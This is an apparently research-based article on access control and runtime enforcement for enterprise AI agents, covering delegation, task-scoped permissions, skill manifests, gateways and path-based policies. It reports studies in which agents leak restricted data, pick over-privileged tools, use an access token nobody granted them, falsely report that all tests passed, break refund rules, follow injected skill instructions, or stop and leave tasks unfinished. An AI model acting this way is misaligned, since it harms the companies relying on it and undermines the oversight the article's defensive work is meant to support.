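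Companies can already get narrower credentials without a new standard. For example, Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. Researchers have also proposed an OAuth extension with a separate delegation token that would link the user, the agent and the scope.

Official work on agent identity is at an earlier stage, since NIST asked for advice in its concept paper and set no requirements. A company that buys agents from several suppliers this year will probably have to define its own delegation record.

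### Searching documents with the requester's rights

The same principles apply when an agent only reads. A company search tool may build its index with an account that can open every document. If the release agent searches that index with the tool's access, the results could include a confidential incident report or another team's salary plan. The engineer then learns the contents from the agent's summary, without any check on whether they are allowed to open the file.

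The search therefore has to exclude documents that the requester can't open, and do so before any text reaches the model. Ibrahim and Li recommend that an employee's assistant inherit the employee's existing rights to documents, so that the company doesn't have to rewrite its policy for agents. Each passage in the index needs to keep the access list of the document it came from, and the index has to pick up changes to that list quickly, so that someone who loses access to a folder in the morning can't still question an agent about it that afternoon.

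The agent's own limits should narrow the results further. An engineer who manages people may be entitled to read their performance reviews, but the release agent doesn't need them. The right to read a document also doesn't include the right to send it elsewhere, as Zhou and Zhang point out. If the agent posts its summary in a channel with thirty members, checking the engineer's access isn't enough, because some of the other 29 may not have the same access.

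### A test with a privileged specialist

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement close to letting a capable agent read everything and trusting it to share only what is appropriate. An employee's assistant could look up only public information in a company directory. For anything else, it had to ask a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which could open complete records. The employee asked an ordinary planning question and never requested private data. The specialist replied to the assistant, which then answered the employee.

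The researchers deliberately made the set-up vulnerable. The request to the specialist didn't include the employee's identity or access rights. The specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust the assistant and give complete answers, and the database returned every field. But the specialist had a tool for asking about the request, and the reply would have identified the employee and the fields they were allowed to see.

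Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (77.8%) across ten models, and every model leaked at least once. Specialists used the question tool in six runs, always after opening the record. They asked about business matters, such as which financial year applied, but never about who the employee was or what the employee could see. When a specialist included restricted information in its reply, the assistant passed it on in 70 of 73 cases.

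In the HR runs, the agents never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. The models apparently treated salary as sensitive without being told to, but what they withheld didn't match the company's rules. In one finance run, the agent gave a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910 to an employee who had asked about a project's budget.

The test also shows why relying on a filter at the end is risky. Ma and colleagues planted unique markers in the restricted fields, but a search for these markers found only 32 of the 70 leaks because the agents often paraphrased. A search for a list of telltale phrases found 64, but compiling the list required knowing the secrets in advance.

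They then changed the workflow so that each request to the specialist had to include the employee's identity, the subject of the request and the fields the employee could see. A program supplied the correct values and rejected requests that lacked them. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee. With so few runs, the true leak rate could be as high as 16%.

The repaired system's answers may not have been very useful. Ma and colleagues counted the task as answered if the reply contained one relevant keyword. In one run the program rejected all three requests to the finance specialist, and the assistant fell back on the public directory and reported "allocation pending". The specialist could also still open the full record and was instructed to return only the permitted fields. It would be safer for the database to withhold the other fields.

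### Fitting permissions to the task

In the payments example, the permissions the task needs are the hardest of the four sets to write down. A person could list them for each request, but that would take much of the time the agent saves. Noyan tested whether software could predict them from the request.

The test used 600 invented requests to agents in six departments of an imaginary company. Each request had a label listing the smallest set of permissions it needed from a list of fifteen, which included reading a database and sending an external email. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, and the fifteen weights add up to 31. A small language model was trained on 500 of the requests and then predicted permissions for the other 100.

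Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure that comes from giving every agent all fifteen permissions. Limits by department and task together removed 84.4%. Both figures overstate the benefit, since few companies would give a legal assistant the same access as an engineering agent. Department limits alone are closer to what companies do now, and adding the task predictions still removed 78.3% of the exposure those limits left.

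A system that refused every permission would score 100% on this measure, so wrongly denied permissions matter just as much. With both limits in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that such a system should be used to block actions only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks really needed, averaged across the fifteen types) was at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

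A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made the opposite trade-off after seeing six examples:

| Result on 100 requests | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks with a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

A company could use the small model for dangerous permissions and the larger one for harmless ones, or let the agent request any permissions it lacks. But someone has to spend time on each request, which is a particular problem if the need for one only becomes clear during a rollback.

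Better models may not remove all these errors. One permission, to read a database, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covered both harmless and confidential tables, so the model could not allow access to one and refuse the other. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by data sensitivity. Someone would have to label the data first, which is a good reason to include the data classification field in a service's metadata.

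The predictions also depend on the wording of the request, so someone who can insert text into it could make the model grant too much access. The department limit added almost nothing to the measured reduction while the predictions worked, but it would still apply if someone fooled the model.

### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Even a well-chosen set of permissions can give an agent several ways to do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios to see which way an agent picks. Each scenario offered three standard tools and three with more power than the task required, and any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools use the normal HR process, with its checks and notifications. The stronger ones write directly to the employee database, skip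 the HR department, or use master credentials to update every company directory.

The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as maintenance downtime, but a second call would have worked. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a standard one to try. Six of eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B (a small open model), 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.2 chose stronger tools more often after standard ones failed. It did so immediately in only five scenarios, after one failed tool in 13, and after two in 35. An agent that uses standard tools in a demonstration, where everything works, may choose stronger ones during an outage.

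General safety training didn't fix this. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more of them, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense, because a request to change an employee's manager isn't harmful. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

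An easier remedy would be to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

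| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The middle column shows a weakness in the original measure. Once an agent had tried all three standard tools, the benchmark no longer counted using a stronger one as a mistake, although a simple retry would have worked. With labels alone, the model mostly tried the standard tools first and then used a stronger one. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry.

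The information about power in the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced these labels with ones of similar length about response times, no model improved significantly and two got worse. This is mildly encouraging for MCP's optional labels for destructive tools, although the researchers found no study of whether agents use those labels.

Cautious agents can also leave work unfinished. Without extra help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a nuisance when the task is to change an employee's manager, but for a production release, many companies would prefer it to an agent that uses the master credentials.

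Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If the payments release never needs a tool that can change every service in the company, the safest choice is to leave that tool out of the agent's permissions.

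## Will an agent follow a rule it has only read?

The release skill for payments-api requires approval from the on-call engineer if the service is tier 1. An agent that reads this rule will probably ask for approval. But if it overlooks the rule, or decides that an urgent fix can't wait, it can still release the service, because its credential works without approval. To prevent this, a company needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each action.

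### Why put rules in the skill at all?

Bakal wants companies to write permissions, approvals and other limits into each skill rather than rely on an external policy engine alone, partly so the agent can plan around them. Suppose an engineer asks for a release at 15:55 and the change window closes at 16:00. An agent that knows about the window can offer to do the release the next morning. An agent that doesn't know will look up the service, check the tests and wake up an approver before the deployment system rejects the release.

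The other main reason to put rules in a skill is that they stay with the instructions. Any agent that loads the release skill also gets the approval rule, so a company with three kinds of agent doesn't have to explain the rule three times. Software can also check the limits in several skills for conflicts before a job starts.

Privacy researchers had a similar idea for personal data in the early 2000s, called "sticky policies". These are conditions, such as "delete after a year" or "do not use for marketing", that stay with data when one organisation passes it to another. Attaching conditions to data doesn't enforce them, so some designs encrypt the data and have a trusted third party release the key only to recipients that accept the conditions, though a recipient with the key can still break them.

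Rules in a skill have the same weakness, because another company's agent may load the skill and ignore fields it doesn't recognise. Bakal partly allows for this by assuming, as with permission scope, that the runtime will reject any tool call beyond what the skill declares. So Bakal also relies on enforcement outside the model, despite describing the approach as a shift away from such enforcement.

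Bakal objects to enforcing rules only at runtime because somebody would have to anticipate everything an agent might do. This is true if the runtime uses a list of forbidden actions. If it instead blocks everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions, somebody has to predict the agent's legitimate needs rather than its mistakes, and an incomplete list will stop useful work.

If the runtime takes the limits from the skill, anyone who can edit the skill can widen them. Code review may be enough protection for a skill that colleagues wrote, but the company has to set the limits itself for a skill from a public marketplace.

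### The allowed-tools field

The standard skill format has an "allowed-tools" field. In Claude Code, Anthropic defines it as the tools that Claude may use without asking for permission while the skill is active. Other tools remain available under the usual rules, even though an author who writes "allowed-tools: metrics.read deploy.canary" might reasonably expect the agent to use only those two.

The field can therefore reduce oversight. If Claude Code would normally ask a person before using the deployment tool, adding that tool to the list lets it proceed without asking. Other agents may treat the field differently, since support may vary according to the specification, which Willison quotes.

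*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the field "a grant, not a restriction". The study covered 6,061 skills from two public marketplaces, and only 770 listed any tools in the field. A language model read each skill's files and estimated what the skill could do. By that estimate, 59% of the 770 lists understated the skill's abilities. The field can't express access to passwords or other credentials, so even a careful author couldn't have declared it.

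Studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite problem, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues convincingly explain the difference. Developers had a reason to request plenty of permissions because an app couldn't use one it hadn't requested, whereas a skill's author has little reason to write a complete list of tools because the skill can also use unlisted ones.

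A company can set real limits in Claude Code, but it has to do so elsewhere. Anthropic's guide for developers sets out the order in which the program checks a tool call:

1. Hooks, which are the company's own scripts, can block the call.
2. Deny rules block it.
3. Ask rules send it for confirmation.
4. The session's permission mode may settle it. One mode approves almost everything.
5. Allow rules approve it.
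6. If nothing has settled the matter, the developer's own code decides, often by asking a person.

Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that approves almost everything. Ask rules take precedence over allow rules, so a company can require confirmation for the deployment tool even if an allow rule would approve it. A validator, such as a script that checks the change window, can run as a hook before each deployment, even if the agent doesn't call it.

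For skills that Claude Code downloads from a user's Claude account, Anthropic says a tool grant goes through this normal process. An organisation can also accept only the permission rules in its own managed settings, in which case the skill's grant has no effect. This seems sensible for a company whose employees install skills from outside.

### An experiment with a rules file

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how much a file of rules changes what coding agents do. The 278-word file told agents, for example, to use exact decimal arithmetic for money and to keep passwords out of the code. Four agents worked on small programs for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

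The agents did each task with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Hidden tests then checked whether the finished program did what the task asked.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% of tests passed | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
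| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| All four | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

Almost all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which had followed one of the rules too strictly. For operations that a caller might repeat by accident, such as a payment, the rule required each request to include a unique key so that the program could recognise a repeat and not charge the customer twice. The file also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

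Codex CLI wrote a program that required the key for operations where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests didn't send a key, so the program rejected their requests. The other three agents put the task first. Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict and accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. A better file might have prevented these failures, but people who write rules for agents will often create conflicts like this without noticing.

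In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did. The tests it had written itself did pass. If a company checks compliance by asking the agent whether it followed the rules, it may get a "yes" based on the agent's own interpretation of them.

### What happened at the boundaries

Dhuri also gave three of the agents tasks in which they might do something forbidden. These tasks involved four kinds of boundary: a service that refused the agent's request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted software package. For each task, the rules file had one extra rule about the boundary involved.

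At the first three boundaries, a program called a gate checked each request to the service against a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones. The agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of the 90 gated steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. Three of the attempts came in the 45 steps without the rules file and two in the 45 with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five.

A difference of three to two could easily be chance. Dhuri's script also had an error. It was meant to run the agents with and without the rules file, first with no gate and then with one, but it turned the gate on in all of these runs. We therefore don't know how often the agents would have crossed these boundaries without the gate, or whether the file would have made a difference. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45.

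The planted package had no gate in any condition. No agent added the package in 15 runs without the rules file or in 15 runs with it, so the file could not have improved the result.

One result suggests that the extra rule may have helped. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token at the destructive shortcut that nobody had given it for the task. With the file, which forbade this, it tried this in one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. The sample is tiny, and Dhuri plans a larger test.

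Other studies that Dhuri cites show that written instructions can strongly affect what agents do. Xu and Wu found that agents followed an instruction file that no longer matched the project's code in about 90% of choices. When they added one sentence to correct this, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. An agent also has to read the rule. Yang, He and Zhou found that, without a reminder, agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

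The most direct comparison comes from ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the agent only had the rules in its prompt. Better models will probably raise the second figure. But even if an agent followed the approval rule 98% of the time, a company making 200 releases a month would still send out four of them without approval.

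### From metadata to a decision

An enforcement point needs more information than the name of the tool the agent requests. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi et al., 2026), a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, describes each request by its principal, action, resource and context. This structure comes from Cedar, an existing language for access rules. Like Cedar, Open Policy Agent and the older standard XACML keep access rules outside the application.

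For the payments release, the process could look like this. The values and the notation are invented.

```
request
  principal   the engineer, through the release agent
  action      release version 2.3.1
  resource    payments-api in production
  context     Tuesday, 14:12 UTC

attributes                            source
  engineer's role   deployer          staff directory
  agent's role      deployer          agent registry
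  service tier      1                 service catalogue
  tests for 2.3.1   passed            build system
  approval          on-call engineer  approvals system

policy
  allow if both roles are deployer
    and the tests passed
    and it is a weekday between 09:00 and 16:00
    and (the tier is 2 or 3, or the on-call engineer approved)
  otherwise deny

decision      allow
log           request, attributes, policy version, decision, time
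```

The agent writes only the tool call. The enforcement point adds the engineer's identity from the session and the record of delegation, and fetches the other attributes from the systems that hold them, because the agent may be wrong about them. If the agent could fill in the approval field itself, it could misread a chat message as approval and record an approval that nobody gave.

The policy also requires approval when the tier is missing, because an empty value is neither 2 nor 3.

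An "allow" decision can come with conditions, which Raghav and colleagues call obligations, such as writing an audit record or notifying someone. In the example, the enforcement point could allow the release and also send the message to the owning team, so that sending it doesn't depend on the agent.

The log should record the policy version and the attribute values at the time of the decision, as it does for the service's owner.

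A company also has to decide what happens when the catalogue is down and the enforcement point can't look up the tier. Blocking a release is the safe choice, but blocking a rollback might leave customers using a faulty version, so rollbacks probably need a simpler policy that depends on fewer systems.

All of this works only if the agent has no other route to the service. If its credential also works directly on the production cluster, the agent can release software without sending a request to the enforcement point. Anthropic's guide describes a smaller version of this problem. A deny rule can stop Claude's file tools and common commands from writing to a folder, but a script that Claude runs could still write there unless the operating system blocks it.

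### SkillGuard

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an enforcement point that takes its limits from a manifest, a file accompanying each skill. The manifest lists permissions, such as reading files, sending data to the web or installing software, and marks each one as allow, confirm (ask the user) or deny. A permission can also have constraints, such as applying only to files in the current project.

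SkillGuard runs as a hook before each tool call. Because different agents have different names for the same tool, it translates the call into a permission and looks for that permission in the current policy. The policy combines the company's defaults, the manifests of the loaded skills and anything the user has approved during the session. If the user approves an action for the whole session, the original constraints still apply.

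Terminal commands are harder to check because one command can run a script that reads files and contacts a website. SkillGuard uses a small AI agent to read the command and the script and work out which permissions they need, then checks those permissions against the policy. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills. An earlier benchmark of attackers' instructions supplied each skill in a safe version and in versions with a harmful instruction added. Some of these instructions were obvious, while others looked like a normal part of the work. The table shows the results for the disguised ones.

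| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard | Proper tasks completed without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% | 54.0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% | 6.0% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% | 20.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% |

Success rates for the obvious attacks fell from 36.7% to 18.0%, a useful but incomplete reduction. Pan and colleagues approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared. They expect real users to refuse some of these requests, which could stop more attacks, but users who click "allow" by reflex would be no better protected than in the test.

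Many of the remaining attacks needed only permissions that the skill already had. An email skill needs permission to send email, and SkillGuard can't distinguish a message the user wanted from one the user didn't. A skill that edits documents can also use its permission to make a harmful edit. Pan and colleagues suggest narrower permissions, such as a list of the websites that a skill may contact. This would help keep a skill from sending data to a stranger's server, but not from making a harmful edit to a document it is supposed to change.

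The test also favored SkillGuard because two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills, which gave the attackers no chance to request extra permissions. On a public marketplace, the person who adds a harmful instruction could also add the permission for it, so a company would have to review the manifest or write its own.

Codex CLI completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, perhaps because some manifests lacked permissions that the work needed. Its runs also took nearly twice as long on average, partly because it replanned each time SkillGuard refused a call. This replanning supports Bakal's argument that an agent should know the rules in advance. Claude Code tended to stop after a refusal, and its runs became 43% shorter.

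SkillGuard has permission types for technical resources such as files, networks and passwords, but none for a company's own services. A manifest could let the release skill call an external system, but to limit the skill to payments-api, the company would have to add a further constraint and connect the manifest to its service catalogue.

### A gateway for every agent

SkillGuard has to run inside each agent's software. A gateway is a separate system that the agents' network traffic passes through, so one team can apply the same rules to many agents. Google Cloud sells one as part of its agent platform.

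Each agent has its own identity, which the gateway verifies before checking the company's access policies. These policies specify which agents can use which tools and endpoints in the registry, and the gateway blocks any connection they don't allow. If no policy gives the release agent access to the payroll system, the agent can't connect to it through the gateway, even if its skills include instructions to do so.

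These policies are fairly broad, since access to the deployment server may cover every service it handles. But the gateway can also pass a decision to another system, so a company could connect the gateway to a policy engine that looks up the tier and the approval for payments-api.

The gateway also has an audit mode that records what it would have blocked but lets the traffic through. Google Cloud recommends checking these records before turning on enforcement. The records would be a good way to find the kind of missing permission that may have held back Codex CLI with SkillGuard. Audit mode provides no protection, so a company would want to keep the trial short or run it outside production.

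A gateway checks only the traffic that reaches it. An agent that deletes files on an engineer's laptop may send nothing over the network, so the company still needs controls on the laptop. Google Cloud's page describes how the gateway works but gives no figures for how many harmful actions it stops.

### Exact rules and plain language

Most of Google's access policies define exactly which tools an agent can access. The platform also accepts "semantic governance policies", which people write in ordinary language. Google Cloud presents them as a way to enforce business rules on how agents use tools, including rules against combining permitted tools in unsafe ways.

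A plain-language rule such as "Don't release anything risky just before a holiday" takes a few seconds to write. To make it exact, somebody has to define "risky" and "just before" and keep a list of holidays. Some useful rules may never have an exact version, because people can recognise a risky change when they see one but can't list the signs in advance.

An exact rule is as predictable as a validator, and an administrator can test it on last month's releases. When a rule is written as a sentence, software has to interpret it each time, and a model may answer differently when the wording of the request changes. Dhuri's four agents read the same rules file, and one applied it differently from the rest. Moving the rule from the agent's instructions to a gateway doesn't remove this ambiguity.

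A separate model that only reviews actions isn't tasked with finishing the release, so it should be less likely to justify skipping approval. The review also doesn't depend on the agent requesting it. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, for example, a second model reviews actions such as terminal commands and network requests before they run.

It would be sensible to let such a model add restrictions but not remove them. Claude Code applies its deny rules before consulting the second model, so the model can't approve something that a deny rule forbids. For the payments release, an exact policy could require approval for every tier 1 service, and a model could add a further check if the release looked unusual. If the model made a mistake, it might delay a harmless release or miss an unusual one, but it couldn't waive the approval.

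### Dividing up the release record

Some lines in the release record are easy to enforce outside the model, while others depend on the agent.

| Line in the record | What software outside the model can do |
|---|---|
| Change window | Block a release that starts too late to finish in time |
| Approval | Block the release until the approvals system has a record |
| May change payments-api only | Reject calls that name another service |
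| Send 5% of traffic first | Refuse the full release until the trial has finished |
| Watch errors for 10 minutes | Measure them itself and stop the release if they pass the limit |
| Tell the owning team | Send the message itself |
| Find the service the engineer meant | Check that the engineer may release the service the agent chose |

The rules should also stay in the skill, so that the agent can plan for them and explain to the engineer why a release has to wait. Ideally, the company would keep each rule in one place and generate both the policy engine's version and the skill's version from it. Otherwise, someone might extend the change window in the policy engine but leave the old hours in the skill, and the agent would keep refusing releases that the company now allows.

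The last line of the table is the hardest to enforce. If the engineer may release both payments-api and payments-web, the enforcement point can't determine which one the engineer meant. A correct service binding makes a mix-up less likely, and a message such as "Release payments-api 2.3.1 to production?" gives the engineer a chance to catch one.

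## Can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can pass the check on every tool call and still do something the company would never have allowed, because the calls are harmful in combination. Bakal thinks skills largely solve this problem, because a workflow that an agent assembles from several skills inherits every skill's constraints and validators. Bakal concludes that governance is "safe by construction" and compares this to type safety in programming, where well-typed parts make a well-typed program.

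The union keeps each skill's rules in force when skills are combined. If the release skill requires approval for a tier 1 service, that rule still applies when the release is one step in a longer job. But each rule was written for a single skill, so the union has no rules about combinations of skills. Type safety is limited in the same way, since a compiler can confirm that a payment function receives a number, but the program may still pay the same bill ten times.

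### Ten refunds and one email

Suppose a customer-support agent has a refund skill whose only constraint is that refunds over $500 need approval. A customer complains about one item after another, and the agent issues ten refunds of $500. Because the workflow only repeats the same skill, the union of its constraints is still that one limit. Each refund meets the limit, but the company has paid out $5,000 without anyone's approval.

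A limit on single refunds is easy to enforce. In tests reported in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a simulated authorisation layer rejected refunds above $500, and no call that broke a limit went through. But ten refunds of exactly $500 would pass this kind of check.

The same support agent is also allowed to read customer records and email suppliers about late deliveries. One day it reads a customer's record, then emails a supplier a summary that includes the customer's home address and payment history. The agent has an open case, as the lookup skill requires, and the supplier is on the approved list, as the email skill requires.

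| | Ten refunds | Records and email |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the union | No refund above $500 without approval | Read records only for an open case; email only approved suppliers |
| Missing rule | No more than $1,000 to one customer in a day without approval | No customer data to suppliers |
| Who should set it | The owner of the payments service | The owner of the customer records |
| Fact the check needs | How much the customer has already received | What the agent has read and what the email contains |
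| Where that fact could sit | A ledger shared by every agent that issues refunds | Labels on the data, and a log of the agent's steps |

The $1,000 limit could go in the refund skill, but the running total can't, because a skill's files stay the same from one run to the next. Bakal's invariant validators come closest to solving this, since one could keep spending within a budget throughout a multi-step operation. This would work if all ten refunds belonged to one operation. If the customer opens a new chat for each refund, the validator starts again from zero unless it reads the total from a ledger outside the skill.

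The rule about customer data makes more sense attached to the customer records than written into either skill, because it then applies whichever skills an agent uses. The email skill's developer can't list everything an agent might have read beforehand, nor can the lookup skill's developer list every place the data might go next.

### How often safe skills combine badly

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can alone. The smallest case has three capabilities. In a company, these could be reading customer records, emailing outsiders, and leaking customer data, which requires the other two. This simple case is enough to show that checking agents separately can't guarantee they are safe together.

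In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills that are safe individually become dangerous together, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They scanned each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten dangerous combinations of capabilities. Individually, 651 skills contained none of these combinations. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, 22.25% contained at least one when the two skills' capabilities were combined.

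Most of these alarms were false because the scanner only matched patterns in text. A person reviewed 200 of the flagged cases, with access to two language models' opinions. Based on that review, an estimated 18.2% of flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, though that figure depends on a further assumption. At the same rate, a library of 87 skills like Yahoo's would contain about 150 risky pairs. The rate may well be lower for skills that a company writes and reviews itself.

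The check runs when someone installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. But it can only warn about a combination of skills or refuse it, and the support agent needs both of its skills to follow up on late deliveries. A more precise rule has to depend on what the agent has done so far.

### Rules about the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies that examine an agent's path, which is the sequence of steps it has taken on a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. The supplier example might look like this:

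```
step   type         input                       output
1      tool call    open case 4471              customer asks about a late order
2      tool call    read the customer's record  address, orders, payments
3      model call   the case and the record     draft email
next   tool call    send email to supplier      (doesn't exist yet)
```

Before the agent sends the email, a program outside it scores the proposed step against each policy. A policy is a function with four inputs:

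- the agent, including its registered purpose, owner and level of risk
- the path so far
- the proposed step
- a shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read data from one side of an information barrier

The score is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the step would violate the policy. Like a validator, a policy has to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. The program then combines the scores p1 to pn into the risk that the step violates at least one policy:

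risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

One of the example policies applies only when a step sends data outside the company. Its score is the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read, divided by the highest possible rating. If customer records rate 4 out of 5, the email to the supplier scores 0.8. Another policy discourages very long runs and might add a score of 0.1. The combined risk is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.82. If the agent had read only public product information, the data policy's score would be 0 and the combined risk would be 0.1. The company chooses which scores allow the step, which pause the task for a hint or a person's approval, and which end the task.

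Static permissions are a special case in which the policy ignores the path, the shared state and the content of the step. The score is 0 if the agent's list of permitted actions includes this type of action, and 1 if it doesn't. The support agent's list includes sending email, so the score is 0 whatever the agent has just read. Intersecting several permission lists gives a shorter list, but the score still doesn't depend on the path.

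The formula gives the true probability only if violations of different policies are independent, and violations of two policies about customer data probably aren't. Small scores also add up, so twenty policies that each give 0.05 produce a combined risk of 0.64, which could stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend starting new policies in a log-only mode, like the audit mode of Google's gateway.

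They also want each company to set a limit on the expected violations across all its agents, but the total counts only the score of the last step in each task. This looks like a mistake. If the agent emails the supplier and then closes the case, its last step sends nothing outside the company, so that step scores 0 under the data policy. Counting the highest score in each task would be safer.

Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a product along these lines, but the paper reports no experiments. The product's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with real violations.

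Others have built narrower rules that depend on the steps an agent has already taken. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the only restriction is a list of permitted tools, an agent that may view transactions and send money could send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy language can require the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a person and an amount that appear in them.

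*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shop that refunds purchases only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. A simulated customer insisted on a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Agents with capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule even though it was in their instructions. The paper's system looks up the order before the refund call and enforces the rule outside the model.

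A path normally covers one task, so none of these rules can track the total refunded across ten separate chats. Kaptein and colleagues' shared state could hold such a total, but their version records data sensitivity, barriers and delegations for tasks in progress, not money.

### Effects and running totals

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that companies should authorise effects instead of permissions. A permission names a tool, such as the one for sending email. An effect describes a consequence by specifying the action, the resource and, where relevant, the recipients and amount. "Disclose the delivery question to the supplier" and "disclose the customer record to the supplier" are different effects, although the agent uses the same tool for both.

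To check a call, the enforcement point needs an "effect contract", a signed list of everything the call could cause, given its inputs. Wei and Xiong take this idea from Zhou and Zhang. The call goes ahead only if the company has authorised every effect on the list. For the refund call that also writes to the finance ledger, the contract would include the ledger entry.

The method depends on accurate contracts, which somebody has to assemble from documentation and tests when the service is an outside one. The check misses any effect that the contract omits. If the most precise contract available for the email service is that a message may disclose anything to anyone, the check will also block harmless messages.

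Amounts need a further rule, because limits on separate agents don't add up to a limit on the task. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase will make two. Their solution is a shared ledger in which an agent reserves an amount before spending it. Checking the total and reserving the amount have to happen as a single operation, as this invented example shows:

```
limit for one customer: $1,000 a day     refunded so far: $600

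without reservations
  agent A checks the total: $600, so $300 is within the limit
  agent B checks the total: $600, so $300 is within the limit
  both pay, and the total is $1,200

with reservations
  agent A reserves $300, and the total is $900
  agent B tries to reserve $300, which would make $1,200
  the ledger refuses, and agent B asks for approval
```

Wei and Xiong prove that such reservations keep spending within the limit, however many agents share the task. They assume that the ledger works and that services accurately report what they did. If a refund times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the ledger counts it as paid until someone finds out.

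A limit for each task isn't enough either, since five tasks with a $1,000 limit each allow $5,000 in total. Wei and Xiong therefore add a rolling limit for each principal. For refunds, the company would also need a limit for each customer. Otherwise, ten support employees could each have an agent refund the same customer once, and all ten would stay within their own limits.

A policy rule can't keep a running total by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, that adds the current session's spending to the value of the proposed action, with both numbers supplied from outside the rule. Because the spending is counted per session, a new chat would start at zero. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include reservations. But it approves a payment if any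 one policy permits it, which is the opposite of Bakal's union, so a generous temporary policy would override a strict permanent one.

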